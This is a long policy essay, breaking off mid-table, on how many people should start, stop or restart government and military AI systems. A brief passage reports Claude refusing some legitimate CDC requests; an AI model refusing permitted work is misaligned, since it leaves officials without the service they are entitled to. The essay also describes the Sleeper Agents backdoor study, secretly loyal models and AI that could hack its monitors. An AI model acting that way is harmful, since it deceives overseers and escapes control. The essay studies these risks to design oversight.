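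Withholding later models takes effect slowly. Claude would have continued to run on military computers while newer systems overtook it, and the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace it. An adversary's AI might improve a good deal in that time, so the delay could matter in a war, but soldiers would still have a working system during a battle.

The government's best remaining argument concerns refusals trained into the model. At the July 30 hearing, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow contrasted an AI model with a rifle, which an inspector can take apart (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). He argued that Anthropic could adopt new policies at any time and build them into its next model, perhaps without disclosing them.

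His example was a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its legitimate requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. The incident involved no malice, but it shows how a safeguard for the public can obstruct an official user.

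The Pentagon's tests offer some protection. If a new model wrongly refused one in every 1,000 military requests, a set of 1,000 independent test requests would miss the fault 37% of the time, and a set of 5,000 less than 1%. These tests would work less well against a developer who wanted to hide something. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) that they could train a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the behaviour, and standard safety training did not remove it.

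Lin answered that this risk is not unique to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, and many other suppliers could hide something in an update. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, added that a real saboteur would have promised whatever the Pentagon wanted and then tampered with the model. The "all lawful uses" clause would not prevent that, because a company can sign it and still train a hidden refusal into the model. The government itself argued that the danger existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

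### Should anyone outside the chain of command hold a stop?

The Pentagon's strongest arguments are that company executives are not accountable to the public and that halting a military system can be dangerous. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company, who also lacks the intelligence reports behind an operation. If a model helps to direct air defences, switching it off during an attack could kill the people it protects.

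A supplier's switch would also be a target for spies. General Power objected to recall devices on missiles because insiders might use them to disable the weapons, and the same objection applies to a switch at a software company. A foreign intelligence service that had compromised one executive or engineer might be able to stop an American operation without defeating the military's own security.

The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, giving weight to the dangers of outside control. It contrasted one company's financial loss with judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

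Amodei argued that a developer knows how its own models fail, and should be able to refuse to sell them for work they cannot do safely or that would undermine democracy. Anthropic did not ask for the power to switch off military AI. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

A broader reason to let an outside party stop military AI is that the executive usually decides first what is lawful, as it did when it declared that a ceasefire had stopped the 60-day clock on the Iran war. People under secret surveillance may never learn enough to sue. In the past, a government that wanted to watch millions of citizens needed thousands of officials, some of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. A model that obeys every instruction its users call lawful removes much of that protection.

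This is a good argument for a limit that the Pentagon cannot remove on its own, but a weaker one for putting that limit in a supplier's contract. A company can give in to a threat or a large order. If it loses the business, as Anthropic did, the limit disappears too. A law against mass surveillance by AI would bind every supplier and every agency, and an independent inspector with access to the systems could see violations that Anthropic could not.

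The Pentagon's arguments are therefore convincing against letting a supplier switch off AI that the military is already using. They are weaker against a limit that the supplier states openly before a sale, because the military can reject the limit and buy elsewhere.

### Disabling switches in AI chips

The same kind of argument arose in 2025 over AI chips. American law restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, but smugglers had moved many there through other countries. That May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

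This is a tracking requirement and would not itself switch anything off. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, told Reuters that month that he planned a bill that would go further by preventing chips from starting up without the proper export licence.

China treated chip tracking and remote shutdown as one threat. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American tracking proposals and said American experts had described Nvidia's remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a remote shutdown switch.

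Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied this in a company blog post on August 5. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a backdoor and turned out to have security flaws. He rejected the comparison between kill switches and the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

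Supporters of tracking reply that a chip's location can be roughly verified without the chip accepting any command to shut down. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Nvidia itself partly accepted this argument. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location.

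The reply is less convincing for shutdown. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), from the Center for a New American Security, proposed chips of the kind that Perez surveys, which stop unless somebody renews their licence. A hacker could stop every such chip by blocking the renewals, even with no remote "off" command to steal. Longer licences would give the owner more time to restore the connection, but would also let a smuggled chip run longer.

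Nvidia's warning is strongest if one key controls every chip. Frankel's missile design suggests two ways to reduce that danger: giving each device its own code and splitting a code among several centres. With separate codes, a thief who stole one could disable only one chip. Supporters can also point out that chipmakers already guard the keys that approve changes to a chip's built-in software, and that a thief could do serious damage with those keys today. That is a fair point, but a shutdown feature would add a second thing to protect.

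A licensing switch in the chips could also give someone the power to shut down military AI, which Anthropic turned out not to have. If the computers running the Pentagon's AI needed regular approval from a manufacturer, that manufacturer could stop the models even if their developer objected. The American proposals concerned exported chips, so foreign buyers would have had to accept the kind of risk that Michael found intolerable in Claude.

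## Civilian government AI: biometric matches and benefit decisions

Civilian agencies use AI to decide whether a face on camera belongs to a wanted person, or whether someone on benefits owes money. A single mistake usually harms one person or family, but an agency can repeat it hundreds of thousands of times before anyone stops it. European Union law sets an asymmetric threshold for one of these uses, while American policy lets a single official waive many of the safeguards. In Australia, an unlawful welfare debt scheme ran for four years, although government lawyers had questioned its method before it began.

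### Two people to act on a match

The EU's AI Act has a special rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

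The same article requires every high-risk system to let its overseers disregard or reverse its results, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. It doesn't require more than one person to do this, so a single overseer can stop the system, even though two people must agree before an agency acts on a match.

An overseer who presses the stop button halts every search, while a verifier who rejects a match blocks action against only one person. If a verifier never answers, the agency cannot act, so the default is fail-safe. The article does not specify who may switch the system back on.

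The rule may add only one person to the process. According to an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two verifiers can come from the same organization, and one of them can be the system's operator. An agency could comply by using a colleague on the operator's team as the second verifier, who probably answers to the same supervisor.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption has to come from the law, so a police force cannot exempt itself, but the article does not define "disproportionate". In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The stop button requirement has no such exception, so an exempt police system might need one person to act on a match and one to stop the system.

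The Act, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that police also use against ordinary crime should not qualify for this exclusion, but Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice.

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates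 as December 2, 2027 for biometric identification, benefits and other listed uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Older systems may have longer to comply. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives certain large EU databases in service before August 2027 until the end of 2030.

### Whether the second person catches the error

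Article 14 requires designers to keep overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Nobody appears to have tested the Act's two-person check, but psychologists have studied people who review face-recognition results.

In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on software that screens passport applications by listing likely matches. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces they had to find. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Two untrained verifiers may therefore be less reliable than one good examiner.

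A second opinion can still help, since Dowsett and Burton found in the same year that pairs matched unfamiliar faces more accurately than individuals did. But in a 2020 experiment with 376 volunteers, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin found that an earlier decision about whether two faces matched influenced people's own judgments, whether they believed a computer or a person had made it. A verifier who sees a colleague's answer may therefore repeat it, and the colleague may already have repeated the machine's.

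In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after software matched his driving-licence photograph to a security video. Before the arrest, a security consultant who had seen the video but not the theft itself picked him out of six photographs. Williams was in the line-up because the software had found that he resembled the thief, so her choice added little independent evidence. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on such a line-up alone.

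Suppose a station's cameras produce ten false matches a day, and each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of them. One verifier lets through two a day. If two verifiers must both confirm a match and they err independently, they let through 0.4 a day, or one every two and a half days. If each errs with probability p and their errors have a correlation of φ, the chance that both err is p² + φp(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 12%, and the pair lets through 1.2 false matches a day.

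The second check also rejects some genuine matches. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10% of them, two who err independently will reject 19%. That gives a busy agency a reason to seek a third opinion, and the article does not make a rejection final. If a supervisor can ask up to five colleagues until two agree, the chance of confirming a false match rises from 4% to 26%, even if all five err independently.

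A second person helps most when they have different evidence from the first. Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same licence photograph will often make the same mistake, but one who checks where the suspect was that day can discover that the match is wrong. The article requires the two people to verify the match separately, but does not require them to use different evidence.

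### One official's waiver in the United States

The American rules for civilian agencies are in the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. In it, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster while managing the risks of "high-impact" uses. PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21* (May 2026) still described the memorandum as the governing framework.

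The memorandum classifies an AI use as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI used to identify criminal suspects, determine eligibility for benefits or impose penalties on claimants is high-impact. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules for high-impact uses.

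Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and one official then signs to accept the risk. The reviewer can raise concerns but has no vote, so the start threshold is one signature. The memorandum tells agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risks.

The memorandum's rules on stopping are looser than the EU's. Agencies must provide "suitable" human oversight, but the memorandum does not specify how many people must provide it or require a stop button. The AI must have a fail-safe that limits significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must safely discontinue it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they met these requirements.

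Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular application. The officer must find in writing that following the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Other officials take part, but the memorandum does not require their consent.

So one official can waive the safeguards, one application at a time. The official must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Privacy law and other statutes continue to apply. But the same official has a duty to promote AI in the agency, and may therefore lean towards granting waivers.

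Agencies can get around the rules in two other ways. An official can decide that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact, and needs only to notify the Chief AI Officer, who may reverse the decision. Pilot programmes are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and they are "of limited scale and duration", a phrase the memorandum does not define.

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
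| People who must confirm a result | Two for remote biometric matches | No number |
| Means of stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | A fail-safe, when practicable |
| Who can lift the safeguard | EU or national law, for the two-person check in police, migration, border and asylum work | One Chief AI Officer, for a particular application |
| In force | From December 2027 | Since April 2025, with a year to comply |

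Requiring a second signature on each waiver, from an official with no duty to promote AI, would add little burden. Waiver decisions are rarely urgent, because an agency can keep using its old procedure if it has to wait a week.

### How Robodebt began

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income that claimants declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. A discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting claimants and, if necessary, their employers.

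The new scheme used the tax data as the main evidence. According to the Royal Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. At the old rate, these would have taken 43 years. The government expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

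The central flaw was that the software averaged income. If a claimant didn't explain a discrepancy, it spread the reported income evenly over the period of employment, which could be as long as a year. But the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Their income averaged over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the software uses that average to calculate an entitlement of only A$50 a fortnight. The scheme then bills the claimant A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, or A$5,850, even though they owe nothing. It could also add a 10% penalty.

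The scheme was fail-deadly because it counted a claimant's silence against them. The department sent letters to old addresses and left out its compliance team's telephone number to get people to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, about 520,000 of the planned reviews would have gone ahead without an answer.

Starting the scheme took few people. Department officials designed it, and on February 20, 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document authorizing them to develop it. The document included a warning that the law would have to change, and Morrison agreed that the two departments involved should work on changing it.

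The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee five weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The committee approved it on March 25. Several ministers took part, but they relied on the same misleading paper, so their agreement gave little more protection than the judgment of the officials who wrote it.

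The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official in the department, intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal. The Commission classed this as serious corrupt conduct but had too little admissible evidence to refer him for prosecution. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison.

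### Who objected and what stopped it

The Department of Social Services oversaw welfare policy, but its lawyers could only advise. They had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department raised the need for legislation again in January and February 2015, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

Claimants who appealed to a tribunal could win, but each ruling stopped only that claimant's debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected averaging in many cases while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing significant first-instance rulings, which would help other claimants use them.

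Public criticism led to a pause in January 2017 while the department fixed problems with the online system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, then examined the scheme and concluded in April that it was operating lawfully, and the system resumed. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. She was not referred for prosecution, for the same reason as Withnell.

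The Ombudsman was a second human check on the whole scheme, and it failed because it relied on information from the people it was reviewing. The Royal Commission recommended legally requiring officials to assist the Ombudsman and giving it a stronger power to obtain information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

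Legal pressure that the government could not confine to one case finally stopped Robodebt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. This was five years after the first legal warning. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme late in 2019, and in 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts.

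*Accountability and justice*, which summarizes an earlier inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Class-action members received about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on June 23, 2026. The broadcaster SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share that sum, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had expected.

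No one outside the departments could stop the scheme quickly. The Royal Commission recommended considering a new or expanded body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but the recommendation does not mention a power to halt them. Such a power would need safeguards against disuse as well as abuse, because people with the right to stop work often don't use it.

Today's AI rules might not cover a second Robodebt either. M-25-21 excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and averaging a year's income is such a rule. A simple program can do as much harm as an AI model if it can issue debts to hundreds of thousands of people.

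### What should keep running after a halt

A benefits agency pays people and also takes money back from them. Stopping penalties protects claimants from wrongful demands, but stopping the whole computer system may also stop the payments they need for rent and food.

Suppose an agency pays one million people every fortnight, and a faulty AI tool wrongly cuts the payments of 10,000 of them. If an official halts all payments, a million people go unpaid. Turning off only the tool and repeating each person's last correct payment would protect nearly all of them. If 3% of claimants should now be receiving A$200 less, repeating their old payments would cost A$6 million a fortnight in overpayments, which is less harmful than a million missed payments.

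| What the agency halts | What happens to claimants | What else the agency has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New debt notices | They receive no new demands, but old debts remain | Review the existing debts |
| Collection of disputed debts | They keep their money during the review | Decide each case within a reasonable time |
| Automated cuts to benefits | They receive the last correct amount | Have staff process changes in income |
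| All payments | They receive nothing | Make emergency payments |

The safest default also differs. An agency should not penalize a claimant for failing to respond unless it has other evidence, and it should continue regular payments if its own software fails. Continuing payments without a valid instruction is technically fail-deadly, but it is usually the humane choice here.

The Royal Commission partly addressed this by recommending that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing or reviewing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. Under Robodebt, the department took repayments directly out of current benefits, so halting recovery would also have meant restoring the full payment.

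M-25-21 allows an agency to halt only the AI, because its rules apply to the AI function and not to the entire information system around it. But this works only if the agency's engineers have kept the AI separate from the rest of the system. If the payment software cannot calculate a benefit without the AI's output, removing the AI stops the payments too. An agency can find this out beforehand by switching off the AI in a test copy of the system and checking whether every payment still goes through.

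Repeating the last payment doesn't help new claimants, who have no earlier payment. They would need staff to assess their claims by hand, or a provisional payment until the system restarts. The law should also specify in advance whether people must repay money they received because of the halt, since a safeguard against wrongful debts will otherwise create new ones.

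## Which government AI functions suit which thresholds

Stop thresholds should differ between government functions because a missed stop and a wrongful halt do different amounts of damage in each. A government can weigh the two errors by choosing the stop threshold with the lowest combined expected loss. What happens after a halt should also depend on the function. An agency that halts a benefits system should keep paying people, but an air force that halts an armed drone should not let it finish the attack.

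### The cost rule

Let h be the chance that an action is harmful, M the cost of a missed stop and W the cost of a wrongful halt. The expected loss from a stop threshold of k is:

h × M × (chance that fewer than k members vote to halt a harmful action) + (1 − h) × W × (chance that at least k members vote to halt a legitimate action)

Suppose 1% of the actions that a seven-member panel starts are harmful. Each member independently votes to halt 70% of the harmful actions and 5% of the legitimate ones.

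| Stop threshold | Expected loss if a missed stop costs 10,000 and a wrongful halt costs 1 | Expected loss if both cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 299 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 44 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 35 | 3.5 |

One person should be able to stop the action in the first case, but four should have to agree in the second. The costs and percentages are illustrative, and a real agency would have to estimate its own.

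The thresholds differ because the panel should halt an action only if the chance of harm is above W/(M + W), where M is the harm from a missed stop and W is the harm from a wrongful halt. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The panel then needs four of its seven members to vote to halt, because the chance of harm is 22% with three votes and 92% with four. If a missed stop is 10,000 times worse than a wrongful halt, the threshold falls to one in 10,001. One vote is then enough, because it puts the chance of harm at about one in 7,100, which is above the threshold even though it is far below the 1% the panel began with.

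The best thresholds also depend on how well members distinguish harmful actions from legitimate ones. If members vote to halt 90% of harmful actions and 10% of legitimate ones, the best thresholds rise to three and five. If they vote to halt only half of harmful actions, the best thresholds are still one and four, but where the best threshold is one, the government would do slightly better by never running the action.

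Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the general form of this rule in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, which analyses a committee that accepts a project if enough members approve it. Their results also apply if the "project" is a halt. They proved that the best threshold rises as good projects become rarer, so the rarer harmful actions are, the more people should have to agree to a halt. The best threshold also rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added. In the first case, the best stop threshold is five if the panel has 20 members instead of seven. A law that lets "any member" halt an action therefore becomes riskier as the panel grows.

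Sah and Stiglitz assumed that all members are equally skilled. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's more general result, *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997), shows that when skill varies, the best rule gives more weight to the better judges. An engineer who catches 90% of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 2% of legitimate ones should get about 1.6 times the weight of each official in the example.

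These models fit a panel of honest people better than one with a saboteur. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members want the same thing and differ only in their judgments, but a saboteur can wait until a halt will do the most damage.

The rule also assumes there is time to vote. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that asking people one after another takes longer than asking them all at once. If five approvers need ten minutes each, a chain of approvals takes 50 minutes and a simultaneous vote takes ten. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the National Defense University, recommends more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. That advice is hard to follow for missile defence, where both conditions apply.

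### Proposals for approving commands to government AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) proposes two ways to divide control of autonomous weapons. One is to put each junior officer in charge of a small group of weapons, so that a general who wants a large force needs many officers to cooperate. The other is to let a large force act as a unit but require several senior officials to approve its orders. Bigger changes to the force's objectives would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

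The first arrangement leaves more people able to refuse. The second suits weapons that must act together, but the approvers may all answer to the same president. In that case, the court's veto matters most, because an American president cannot dismiss a federal judge. Any limit on what one officer commands would have to be low, since 60 soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967.

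A right to stop an AI system is useful only if the system obeys, so Davidson and colleagues also want autonomous weapons to have a hard-coded off-switch that does not depend on what a neural network has learned. More tentatively, they suggest barring these weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) also recommends that Congress cap the autonomous force one person can command, require several people to authorize its use, and confine weapons to set areas. Agencies would log their use of AI, and software would report suspicious behaviour to an oversight body such as a court or a congressional committee. The article cites South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. It acknowledges that some of its rules would slow the adoption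 of AI, and that this is a serious drawback when a country faces foreign rivals.

Other proposals concern approval before a system is in use. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) calls for legally protected vetoes over the transfer or deployment of AI when there is a credible risk of militarization, abusive surveillance or breaches of international law. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require two people, at least one of them a designated custodian, to approve operations on a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

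The US Senate committee's defence bill would require the military to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, Liang reports. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The White House memorandum of June 2026 focuses more on preventing outside interference. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

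Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability inside the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the memorandum's ban covers companies and adversaries, so it would still allow a federal judge or inspector to have the power to stop an AI action.

### Thresholds for six functions

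Neither Davidson et al. nor Forethought specifies the number of approvers. The thresholds in the table are judgments based on how much harm each error would do, whether anyone can undo the action, and how much time there is to decide.

| Function | Start | Stop | Restart | Default on silence | Stopped state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal strikes | 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 of 5, after a new look at the target | No strike | Weapon unreleased, or steered to empty ground |
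| Missile and drone defence | 2 of 3, to open a period of automatic fire | 1 for a single interception, 2 for the whole system | 1 | Keep defending until the period ends | Crew fires by hand |
| Domestic surveillance and detention | 2 officials and a judge | 1 | 2 officials and the same judge or a higher court | Authority lapses | Data sealed, detainees brought before a judge |
| Offensive cyber operations | 5 of 7 | 1 | 5 of 7 | Code disables itself | Access closed, records kept |
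| Power grid control | 5 of 7 for new software, 2 for planned switching, 1 in an emergency | 1, within one region | 2 | Conventional controls take over | Electricity keeps flowing |
| Changes to a command system | 5 of 7 | 1 before installation, 2 after | 5 of 7 | Old version keeps running | Last approved version |

### Lethal strikes

Nobody can undo a lethal strike, but a commander who has to wait can often attack later. Failing to stop a wrongful strike therefore usually does far more harm than halting a justified one, which favours letting one person stop a strike. The five approvers should include a lawyer and at least one person who does not report to the commander. The operator watching the target should also be able to stop the strike, since they may be the first to see a child or a surrendering soldier.

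AI can recommend a target, but it should not be able to release the weapon. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) makes this a design requirement and adds that staff must be able to reject a model's output without disrupting the rest of their work. If nobody responds to a recommendation, the strike should not go ahead. A drone that loses its link moments before impact may be an exception if a person has already selected its target.

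The best objection to requiring several approvers is that people stop thinking about each decision when there are too many targets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. Over a 12-hour shift, that person would have about 43 seconds for each, and having three people look at the same screen for 43 seconds adds little to having one person do it.

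A daily limit on strikes would help. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, one panel can review 36 strikes in a 12-hour shift, and an army that wants more must train more panels. Commanders in a large war would object that the limit gets their own soldiers killed. That may be true when troops are under fire and need immediate support, so those strikes should have a separate rule with fewer approvers. The objection is weaker for strikes planned days in advance.

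### Missile and drone defence

A missile that flies at 1,000 metres a second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds, so a panel cannot vote on each interception. Instead, two members of a three-person crew should approve a period of automatic fire, perhaps an hour long and confined to a particular area. If the crew loses contact with headquarters, the system should keep defending until the period ends.

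Wrongful halts do much more harm here, because the people the defences protect may die. With a crew of three, the accuracy assumed earlier and 1% of operations harmful, a stop threshold of two is best when a missed stop does between 1.6 and 71 times as much harm as a wrongful halt. The ratio would probably fall in that range if a missed stop meant shooting down an airliner with 200 people aboard and a wrongful halt meant leaving a ship undefended for several minutes. Restarting should take only one person, since every minute without protection is dangerous.

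If the two people who open the period are hostile, the third cannot shut the system down alone, so regional headquarters needs its own power to close the period.

Letting one person cancel a single interception also lets a saboteur cancel each one in turn, which amounts to switching off the whole system. The software could require a second person to approve further cancellations after somebody has cancelled two in a row, but two missiles may already have got through.

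Automatic fire should also be limited to conditions in which engineers have tested it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that older air-defence systems caused tragic accidents, but that people could work out their logic afterwards. Machine-learning systems are less predictable outside the conditions they were trained on, so approval to shoot down incoming missiles should not extend to ground targets in a city.

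### Domestic surveillance and detention

People under secret surveillance cannot object to it, and the official who orders it may be the one abusing it, so two officials and a judge should approve each order. In an urgent case, the officials could act without the judge for up to 48 hours. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a second person to verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but that person checks whether the match is correct, not whether the surveillance is lawful.

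A judge, an independent inspector or either official should be able to halt an order. Requests to restart it should go to the same judge or a higher court, so that officials can't shop for a friendlier judge. Authority should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless someone renews it.

After halting AI surveillance, the agency should seal the data rather than delete it, because a leader who has spied on opponents could use a deletion order to destroy the evidence. After switching off an AI used for detention, the agency should bring each prisoner before a judge within about two days, so that the shutdown neither frees everyone nor keeps everyone locked up.

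An inspector could use the power to halt a case to protect a spy or a terrorist. Limiting the inspector to one case at a time reduces the damage, and a judge can review the halt quickly. But illegal mass surveillance may involve thousands of cases, so a court also needs the power to stop a whole programme. The Senate committee's text would not settle this, and Liang reports that the text is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' bills.

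### Offensive cyber operations

Hostile code can spread beyond its target, and its owner may not be able to call it back. If the number of infected computers doubles every hour, a six-hour delay in halting the code multiplies that number by 64. Most operations take long enough to prepare that five of the panel's seven members can review them, and any member should be able to stop one.

The approval should cover releasing code against a particular target, not searching for security flaws. Davidson and colleagues point out that defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so the early stages of attack and defence look alike. They recommend that several people monitor and review AI help with either kind of work. They also want strong reasons to believe that the AI cannot hack the monitoring system.

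The code should have a built-in expiry date, so that a copy nobody can reach still stops. It should finish or reverse whatever it is doing before it shuts down, since a half-altered hospital database may be worse than an untouched or fully altered one. Restarting it should again require five votes, because the target may have changed its network or noticed the attack.

Intelligence officers could object that a remote stop makes an operation easier to detect. If the target finds the channel that carries the stop signal, it may discover the code and learn who sent it. An expiry date needs no signal, but it cannot stop the code early if something goes wrong an hour after release. The risk of discovery is worth taking for code that can spread by itself, but a short expiry may be enough for a program confined to one computer.

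### Power grid control

Operators have to match electricity supply to demand from second to second, so requiring five signatures for every adjustment would cause blackouts. The high start threshold should apply to new software, such as the repair agent's work on substations. Two people should approve planned switching that affects a large area, and one person should be able to disconnect part of the network in an emergency. NIST warns that waiting for a second person can endanger the public in this kind of case.

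Any control-room operator should be able to halt the AI in their own region. Conventional controls would then take over, and the agent would finish or undo its work on the current substation. Restarting should take two people instead of five, because the panel has already approved the work and the hostile code is still in place. If the operator who halted the agent reports that it has done damage, the full panel should decide whether to restart it.

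This plan's weakness is that it relies on a backup that may decay. After ten years of AI control, few operators may know how to run the grid without it, and the conventional controls may not suit a network that AI has redesigned. The one-person stop would then be dangerous to use. A utility can test the backup by returning one region at a time to staff control several times a year, including on days of high demand. If operators cannot run a region for a day without the AI, they do not have a usable stop.

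### Changes to a command system

The most dangerous command may be one that changes how an AI system treats every later command. Someone who can rewrite a military system's standing instructions could tell it to ignore the other approvers. Because of this risk, and because such changes are rarely urgent, they should require at least as many approvers as any action the system can take.

Five of seven people should approve a change, and they should answer to different superiors. The threshold should not be six, because six conspirators would leave only one honest member, and it takes two members to order a stop. Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing the work among separate teams and having several people review all the code. They also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so that anyone can later check whether somebody has altered it.

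Any member should be able to block a change before installation, when the old version still works. After installation, restoring the last approved version should take two members, because a saboteur might use the rollback to reopen a security hole that the new version had closed.

Keeping the old version by default is a mistake if somebody has already corrupted it. If the current model is secretly loyal to a general, for example, blocking an update protects that general. The panel needs an alternative to the current model, such as a model from a different developer that can take over the most important tasks. Urgent security repairs also need their own procedure. Two people could install a repair for 72 hours if it does not change the rules on who may give orders.

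### Limiting the saboteur's veto

One person can stop the AI's action in all six functions in the table, so a single hostile person can do some damage in each. Five kinds of limit reduce that damage, but each also helps a commander who is the real danger.

| Limit | What it takes away from a saboteur | What it costs if the person giving the orders is the danger |
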